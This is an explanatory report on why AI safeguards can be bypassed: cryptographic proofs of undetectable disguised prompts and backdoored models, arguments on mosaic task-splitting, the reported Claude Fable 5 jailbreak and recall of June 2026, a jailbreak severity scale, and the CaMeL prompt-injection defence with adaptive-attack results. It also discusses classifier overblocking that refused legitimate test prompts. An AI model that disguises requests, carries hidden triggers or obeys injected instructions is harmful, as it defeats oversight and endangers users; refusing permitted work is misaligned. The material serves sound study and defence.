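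Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's own. This goes further than their proof, because a filter could use much less than the model and still exceed *t*ᶜ. They are right that real filters are usually weaker than the models they protect. Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) adds that a filter has to decide quickly, while the model may reason at length.

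The proof also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to leave room for hidden content, and that harmful prompts are rare enough that an innocent one almost never triggers the hidden behaviour by accident.

### Why the filter cannot see the disguise

The main ingredient is a time-lock puzzle, which keeps a message secret until someone has done a chosen amount of computation. In the classic version from 1996, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times:

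*r* → *r*² → *r*⁴ → *r*⁸ → …

After each squaring, the solver keeps only the remainder on division by *n*, a product of two secret primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can jump straight to the last number. As far as anyone knows, everybody else has to do the squarings one after another. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. (A large quantum computer could find the primes and take the shortcut. Other puzzles may resist that, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with every kind.)

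A program that writes text makes random choices, which are like a series of coin flips. *G*′ replaces the coin flips with a string that contains the locked harmful request but looks random to anyone who hasn't opened the puzzle. It then writes the prompt that *G* would have written from the same flips, so the prompt reads like an ordinary message. *M*′ recovers the string from the prompt, opens the puzzle and answers the request inside.

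If a fast filter could recognise these prompts, it could also distinguish a locked puzzle from random coin flips without solving the puzzle, which would contradict the assumption that the puzzle is secure. This holds for every filter that runs within the time limit, including one written by somebody who knows exactly how *G*′ and *M*′ work.

If the attacker and the model share a secret key, ordinary encryption can replace the puzzle, and the proof then covers even filters that run somewhat longer than the model. A similar result for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them also assumes a shared key, along with a watermark that survives the rewriting. The main theorem needs no shared secret, so any user could trigger *M*′.

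### Harm hidden in the answer

A filter on the model's answers could detect the harm more easily, because *M*′ answers the hidden request in plain language. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about output filters, for the case where the harm is also hidden in the answer.

This theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and that harm is judged by a measure that neither the model nor the filter has access to. The measure represents what eventually happens when somebody uses the answer, and it may take far longer to compute than either the model or the filter can run. Ball and colleagues show how to construct a malicious model and such a measure so that no efficient filter can distinguish the harmful answers from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

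In the construction, an answer is harmful because it contains a locked message that somebody can later open. A more natural example from the paper is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem has little bearing on a readable recipe for a nerve agent. The user who receives a locked answer also has to work to open it. An easier lock would reduce that work, but it would protect the message only against faster, weaker filters.

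### The argument from long prompts

Two papers from 2023 had already argued that safeguards of this kind have limits. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model itself, without a filter. They treat its output as a mixture of two writers:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved writer, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad writer before the model has read anything. Safety training makes α small. But a prompt *s* changes the weights, and afterwards the odds in favour of the bad writer are

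α / (1 − α) × P₋(*s*) / P₊(*s*)

If the prompt consists of sentences that the bad writer would probably produce and the good one would not, each sentence multiplies the odds by roughly e^β, where β measures how different the two writers are. With enough sentences the bad writer takes over, however small α was. The number of sentences that is sure to be enough is

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 4)

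where behaviour has a score from −1 to 1, and η is how close the model's average score must come to the bad writer's.

If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and η is 0.1, five sentences are enough. Making the bad writer a thousand times rarer increases the number of sentences needed by less than one and a half. This result is discouraging for any training method that suppresses a behaviour without removing it.

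Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. The original model began to behave badly after being fed about three of the copy's sentences, close to the number the formula predicted. A protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

According to the paper's abstract, the theorem covers any behaviour with a non-zero probability, "within the limits of this framework". A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so that condition alone excludes very little. But the theorem also requires a bad writer who stays bad whatever the prompt contains and who remains distinguishable from the good one as the text grows. Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work to establish how well real models fit these assumptions.

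The theorem also concerns only the score of the next sentence. A model could produce hostile text without giving correct instructions for a weapon. A separate filter might well detect several openly hostile sentences in a row, whereas the prompts in Ball and colleagues' proof look harmless.

### Undecidable policies and harmless-looking parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge what a text means or does. It offers three arguments, which rest on quite different assumptions.

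No filter can correctly judge whether every program is harmful. If one could, it could also determine whether any harmless calculation *Q* eventually finishes, because a program that runs *Q* and then deletes the user's files does harm if and only if *Q* finishes. But no algorithm can determine this for every calculation, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. Glukhov and colleagues use a more general result, Rice's theorem, which covers almost any question about what a program does.

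They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, whose memory and outputs are limited. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more exact result. If a model can produce every finite string, a perfect output filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings break the policy. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do harm when run does not. Any filter for such programs therefore makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks all of them also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

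Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven among the first million whole numbers. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) also notes that an undecidable problem can still have solvable cases. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a given use and adversary. They add that exact enforcement can still be possible for an agent's actions if software can observe and stop each one.

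The second argument covers outputs of limited length. If the user and the model can use any reversible code, every permitted text could encode a forbidden one. A filter that has to treat a coded text like the original must then forbid everything or nothing. However, the proof allows codes that are useless in practice. A private code in which "good morning" stands for an entire recipe helps only someone who already has the recipe. Ordinary encryption avoids this problem, but the model must encrypt correctly, and a filter on the input may detect the request.

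The third argument is that a user can split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, ask for each in a separate conversation, and assemble them elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. For example, encrypting files is a normal function of backup software, but it is also part of ransomware. A filter that checks only one conversation can't determine what the user will do with the part requested there.

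In the extreme case, a system that can give only two replies could leak any text one bit at a time. A text of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 conversations, which a provider that monitored accounts would almost certainly notice. More realistic attacks need fewer requests, but the user has to know how the parts fit together. Task-splitting is therefore a more serious problem with skilled attackers than with the novices Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop.

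Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gave a more recent proof of a broader claim. He applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns true statements that a fixed set of rules cannot prove. In June 2026 NIST, where he works, announced that he had shown that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

The 2025 version of the proof does not establish this claim. It shows that the checker cannot verify that every program able to output a particular prompt exceeds a certain length. That length measures how far the prompt can be compressed, which a filter does not need to know to block it. The claim also fails for some policies, since a filter can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly. Vassilev's practical advice, which does not depend on the proof, is to red-team and update constantly to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

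### An existence proof and a practical attack

Ball and colleagues prove that a model with the required weakness exists by building one, *M*′, specifically to have it. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model can already be jailbroken. A chatbot trained without a planted weakness is not known to recover coin flips from a prompt and open a puzzle inside them. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how hard it would be to attack a particular product.

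The results hold only for a filter that has to work with every possible model behind it, so Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates them when it reports that they should hold for any filter-based system.

Some people do need such a filter. A regulator might want to put the same one around models from companies that won't let it inspect their weights. A dishonest developer could then train a hidden mode into a model, much as Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained one to misbehave when given a secret trigger. Ball and colleagues have this situation in mind when they argue that auditors need access to a model's internals. The theorem is less worrying for a company filtering a model it trained itself. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real losses, including the theft of more than $60 million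 from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. That is a good reason to take the construction seriously, though it doesn't show how likely this particular weakness is to appear.

The researchers' experiments are closer to practice than the proof is. They sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts to two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma let through 79%. When the researchers encoded the prompts, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88%, depending on the encoding, and ShieldGemma let through 78% to 92%. But the filters' input also included the decoded prompt, so a lack of computing power cannot fully explain the failures. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers in a related study got encoded requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. These attacks resemble the Base64 jailbreaks of 2023 more than the undetectable prompts in the proof.

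### Larger filters, unreadable text and false alarms

The theorem would not apply if a developer ran a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that somebody would then have to align the filter, and that if people trusted it, they could use it in place of the model. This objection is weaker if the filter is trained only to label requests, since it need not be good at answering them. Still, the cost of running the system could double, and Marinov and Fitzgerald note that inputs designed for the filter might fool it.

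Running a compute-heavy filter only on suspicious prompts would not solve the problem in the theorem's setting. The lightweight filter that screens prompts first cannot distinguish disguised harmful prompts from innocent ones, so it would send them on no more often. The theorem does not cover the probe in Anthropic's newer system, because the probe reads the main model's internal state. A probe could in principle detect a harmful request after the model has decoded it, using very little extra computation, though nobody has proved that it always will.

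Checking the output as well makes the attack harder, because the model must disguise its answer in a way the attacker can decode. This is a serious obstacle for a person who needs clear instructions, but a smaller one for a skilled attacker with a cooperative model.

Filters can also block text they cannot read. This should stop many simple encodings, but it would also block some people who paste in computer data for good reasons. It does not defeat the construction in the proof, where the disguised prompt reads like a normal message. However, that construction needs *M*′. With an ordinary model, the attacker usually has to explain how to decode the message, and a filter can look for the explanation.

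Accepting more false alarms would help very little against prompts the filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones, because the filter must reject both kinds at nearly the same rate. Anthropic's strict prototype refused 44% of ordinary requests. A filter that refused *G*'s prompts at that rate would stop only about 44% of the disguised ones, and an attacker who could keep generating new versions would need fewer than two attempts on average to get through. To stop 99% of the disguised prompts, the filter would have to reject about 99% of the innocent ones.

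## The recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Developers and governments that accept that filters will sometimes fail still have to decide which failures are tolerable. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over one reported bypass, and Anthropic's two newest models went offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anyone could use Fable 5, so only its safeguards prevented the public from using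 the same abilities.

On Thursday evening Amazon called officials about a report by its researchers, who had got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its reason for testing the model is unclear. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback, according to Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (2026).

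An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department directive requiring a licence before it could give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

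This was legally an export control, but it worked as a recall, apparently as officials intended. In a call reported by The Wall Street Journal, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the company could not keep the model available under these terms. Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to the Journal passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

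*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the directive unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and its advisory opinions had held that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

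On June 26 the department let certain trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Reuters saw the letter lifting the controls, and Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

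### The government's case

In his June 12 letter, Lutnick cited a risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller account the next day, which he presented as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks considered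 a bypass that let people operate Mythos serious because Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Press accounts differ on how much of Mythos the bypass exposed. Axios's sources said "portions" of it, while Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that it opened Mythos's full cyber abilities. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had for this. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

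### Anthropic's case and the one outside reader

That Friday evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Such a jailbreak unlocks only a specific behaviour. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

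Anthropic also denied having promised that Fable 5 would resist every jailbreak. When it released the model, it said that perfect resistance was probably impossible. It said its aim was to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect and shut down those that succeeded. It argued that government recalls of every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

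On June 30 Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement. Anthropic had since given the same problems to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

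The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who believed she was the only independent expert to have read the research. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

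Her account supports Anthropic's but is not fully independent, because Anthropic gave her the paper. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her, according to an extract posted by Willison (2026). Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government. Most of the public technical detail therefore comes from Anthropic or a reader it chose.

Dozens of other security practitioners signed an open letter against the controls without having read the research. They wrote that models of this class are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

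Independent experts who defended the directive are much harder to find, though some gave reasons to take the underlying worry seriously. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank CNAS, Ben Hayum described the severity as contested. He also noted that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true because a jailbreak can work over many turns without covering many kinds of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous when they concern high-risk subjects.

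### Two standards for one bypass

Much of the dispute was about what should count as a failure. Officials asked whether someone had crossed the barrier between Fable and Mythos, while Anthropic asked whether crossing it gave that person anything other tools could not provide. If Anthropic's description is right, Fable 5 failed by the first standard and passed by the second.

Mowshowitz thought the directive absurd, but he summarized the argument for the first standard well. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the escape matters more than the flowers. A demonstration may be harmless only because the researchers chose an easy task.

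Anthropic's published comparison does not settle whether the reported technique gave access to Mythos's special abilities. Anthropic showed that weaker models could also find the flaws Fable 5 had found. This is evidence about how difficult Amazon's examples were, but not about what the technique would have extracted from harder code. Mowshowitz proposed a better test, using real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who didn't know where the flaw was would look for it, some using the technique on Fable 5 and others using the weaker models. If the first group did no better, the technique gave no access to Mythos's special abilities.

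Neither standard works well as a rule for recalls. Testers eventually find narrow jailbreaks in every leading model, so a government that acted on any breach would have to recall them all, as Anthropic said. But waiting for a universal jailbreak would mean ignoring a narrow one that reliably enabled one kind of catastrophe, such as an attack on a power grid.

The speed of the decision made things worse. Anthropic, the CNAS analysis and Senator Mark Warner, who favours closer scrutiny of AI, all accept that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but call for a predictable process. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic on the facts but thought it should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

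### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that somebody could get past Fable 5's classifiers without reaching anything dangerous depends on where it had set them. Attackers and defenders do much of the same work, so a classifier cannot sensibly block everything to do with hacking. In a post after the model's return, Anthropic sorted requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
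- **High-risk dual uses**, such as developing exploits, are routine in an authorised security test and dangerous elsewhere.
- **Low-risk dual uses** include finding flaws that other models can already find.
- **Benign uses** include debugging and installing patches.

Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block the first two groups. It also has them block a large fraction of the third and accepts that they will block some of the fourth, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

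As an illustration, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for apparent danger. Real danger begins at 70, but the developer blocks everything above 40, which leaves a margin of 30 points. A jailbreak that makes every request look 20 points safer gets requests up to 60 past the classifier. The developer meant to block those between 40 and 60, but none of them is dangerous. In general, if the threshold is τ, danger begins at *h*, and the jailbreak lowers scores by δ, a dangerous request gets through only if

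δ > *h* − τ

Anthropic said on June 30 that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was of this minor kind.

The margin gives less protection if a jailbreak does not lower every score equally. A disguise that hides a request's purpose may work as well on a request that should score 95 as on one that should score 50. Software flaws are especially difficult to handle because Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot, but how hard a flaw is to find depends on the code. A request to repair a program can look the same whether the flaw is trivial or one that only Mythos would spot. A classifier that also reads the reply has more information. Still, the margin makes it plausible, but no more than that, that Amazon's technique did not unlock dangerous abilities.

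The margin also has a drawback, which users were experiencing before the recall. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company later reduced the number of harmless biology questions that trigger the classifier.

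### What a 99% block rate means

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure describes one known technique. It gives no block rate for a technique that nobody has reported yet, or for a version of the old one that somebody has redesigned to beat the new classifier. Most of the twelve defences that researchers retested in 2025 had also done well against familiar attacks. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number or variety of attempts behind the figure either. (FAR.AI's test in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it too used only fixed attacks.)

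Outside confirmation is limited. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had ordered the controls, so its praise for the old safeguards is striking if Anthropic has reported it fairly. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim that CAISI had done so.

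When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. A user blocked by the new classifier may therefore get much the same help from the older model. The classifier repairs the barrier that officials cared about, but by Anthropic's standard there was little danger to remove.

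Anthropic acknowledges that, in exchange, the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it has not said how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that this is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos. She also expects other US companies to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid export controls of their own. Attackers can use open-weight and foreign models instead. Her argument is strongest for the kind of bug fixing in Amazon's report and weaker against blocking exploits that only a Mythos-class model could write. She accepts that some guardrails should stay.

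### A draft scale for severity

Software companies have long rated security flaws from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent, so officials and Anthropic had no common way to describe what Amazon had found. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

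| Axis | What it measures | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | Widely available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on many | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
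| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

If *G*, *B*, *E* and *D* are the four scores in that order, the provisional level is

CJS-0 if *G* = 0, and otherwise the level that corresponds to *G* + *B* + *E* + *D*

The draft then lets the assessor raise the level but not lower it. The assessor may raise it, for example, if a single output is dangerous enough to require a response by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

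Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In the example, a jailbroken model finds this flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it in December 2021, so *G* is above zero and the other three scores count as well. The assessor could also raise the result, because the draft gives a novel, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

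If someone uses the same jailbreak today and gets the same answer, the attacker gains nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. *G* is therefore zero and the assessment stops at CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works on the first try. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

By the same reasoning, if Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing beyond what other models offered, it was a CJS-0. The scale in effect matches Anthropic's position in the June dispute, since bypassing the safeguards does not by itself raise the rating. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, because blocking one model does little good when a dozen others will give the same answer. But a low score can also mean that the assessor tried the jailbreak only on easy tasks. And as public models improve, the same jailbreak gets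 a lower rating even though attackers have become more capable.

### Criticism and rival schemes

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the draft but warns that CVSS was a poor guide to what organisations should fix first. A CVSS base score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected machine does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS. Anthropic's draft has a similar gap. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that can alter a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot, but none of the draft's four axes records that difference.

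The article also objects to AI companies owning the scale that rates their own products. It recommends bringing the work into the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project of the security organisation OWASP. The article's author and Anthropic are both founding members of that project, so the author has an interest in the recommendation, but the concern about self-grading is still valid.

The CNAS analysis proposed four different axes a few days before the controls ended. "Universality" resembles breadth in Anthropic's draft, "unlocks" combines the danger of the output with whether people could already get it elsewhere, and "diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The fourth, "depth", records whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent, and has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft. Hayum also proposed that CAISI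 and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models, which would address the problem of the easy demonstration.

Anthropic called its draft early and invited criticism, but does not appear to have published a revised version.

### Where to report a jailbreak

A severity scale is useful only if reports reach someone who can apply it, and in August 2026 the usual reporting routes were poor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both accepted reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only through reward programmes. Researchers had to gain admission, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on private criteria. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks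 from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

After the recall, Anthropic opened a different kind of reporting channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about cybersecurity than about weapons because of outside pressure, since the risk from weapons is no smaller.

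They also want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would then have a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. Software security has had such a coordinator, CERT/CC, since 1988. Under this system, an outside body would have graded Amazon's report, and Anthropic would have received it at the same time as the government. But the system would work only if companies cooperated, and the recall may have made them warier of doing so. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

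## Enforcement outside the model: CaMeL and reference monitors

Refusal training, prompt rules and classifiers all rely on a neural network to interpret text correctly. When a model acts through tools, ordinary software can instead check each request against a fixed rule before carrying it out. If the rule allows payments only to three listed accounts, the model cannot send money to a fourth, however a prompt is worded, provided every payment goes through the check.

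Enforcement outside the model is the strongest case for calling an AI safeguard non-bypassable. The check resembles Anderson's reference monitor. The hard part is writing rules that stop attacks without also stopping the user's work. For example, an assistant that may email only three people is safe but of little use. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed CaMeL, a system whose rules depend on where each piece of data came from.

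### One request, step by step

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. Suppose an outsider has edited those notes.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models, as Willison proposed in 2023. The planner sees the user's request but never the notes. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as the notes. CaMeL adds an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs every tool call.

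1. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, before any model has read the notes. The program gets the notes, extracts the address, extracts the document's name, fetches the document and emails it.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planner.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.
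4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that receive the call, its arguments and their tags, and return "allow" or "deny".

The outsider might write in the notes that the assistant should delete the user's files. The quarantined model may well treat this as an instruction, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that deletes anything.

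A cleverer outsider would replace Bob's address with another one. The program already has a step that emails the document to whatever address the notes give, so the two models alone would send it to the outsider. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's design, and the tags are their remedy. When a program computes a value *v* from other values *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, the usual rules for combining tags are

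sources(*v*) = sources(*v*₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(*v*ₙ)

readers(*v*) = readers(*v*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*v*ₙ)

A summary of a private file is therefore as private as the file. A policy can then allow an email containing *v* only if the recipient belongs to readers(*v*). If only the user and Bob may read the document, the interpreter refuses to send it to the outsider's address, or asks the user first. It does not need to detect that anyone has tampered with the notes.

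The outsider could also change the document's name. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives this as another change that CaMeL can prevent from causing an unauthorised flow of data. If the new name belongs to the payroll file, which Bob may not read, the policy blocks the email. But if it belongs to another document that Bob may read, Bob gets the wrong file, because the policy controls where data may go and doesn't check whether the assistant did what the user wanted.

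### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a paper that Shumailov also co-wrote, define the main guarantee, which they call control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if its tool calls stay within a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch. The policies provide a second guarantee, about the data in each call. Together they support this claim:

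*An attacker who controls only the data that tools return cannot make a CaMeL agent call a tool outside its program, or make a call that its policy forbids.*

The claim is that an attacker with any budget or knowledge has zero probability of success. It is based on how the interpreter works rather than on a sample of failed attacks, so it depends on assumptions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for agents, names two of them, a trustworthy request and correct policies. The tags must also be accurate, the interpreter must work as intended, and the agent must have no other way to reach its tools.

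The claim also covers only attacks by outsiders. CaMeL treats the user's requests as trusted, so it does not stop a user who asks for help making a nerve agent.

Control-flow integrity protects less when the program itself is too permissive. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a test task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs with the policy checks switched off, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. Whoever controlled the file could then choose which tools the agent used, so the attack succeeded even though the agent never departed from its program.

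### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

CaMeL's best-known result comes from AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, while the undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended system.

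No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but the benchmark counted two attacks outside it as successes. In one, according to Garby and colleagues, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching wrongly counted the quotation as obedience to the attack.

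Narisetty and colleagues, whose company develops security tools of this kind, warn that most such results come from fixed lists of attacks. The good scores of most of the twelve defences retested in 2025 had also come from such lists. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since tested CaMeL against an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds with only each version's success rate as feedback. The table covers 57 banking, messaging and travel tasks.

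| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Adaptive attack succeeds, no defence | Adaptive attack succeeds, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
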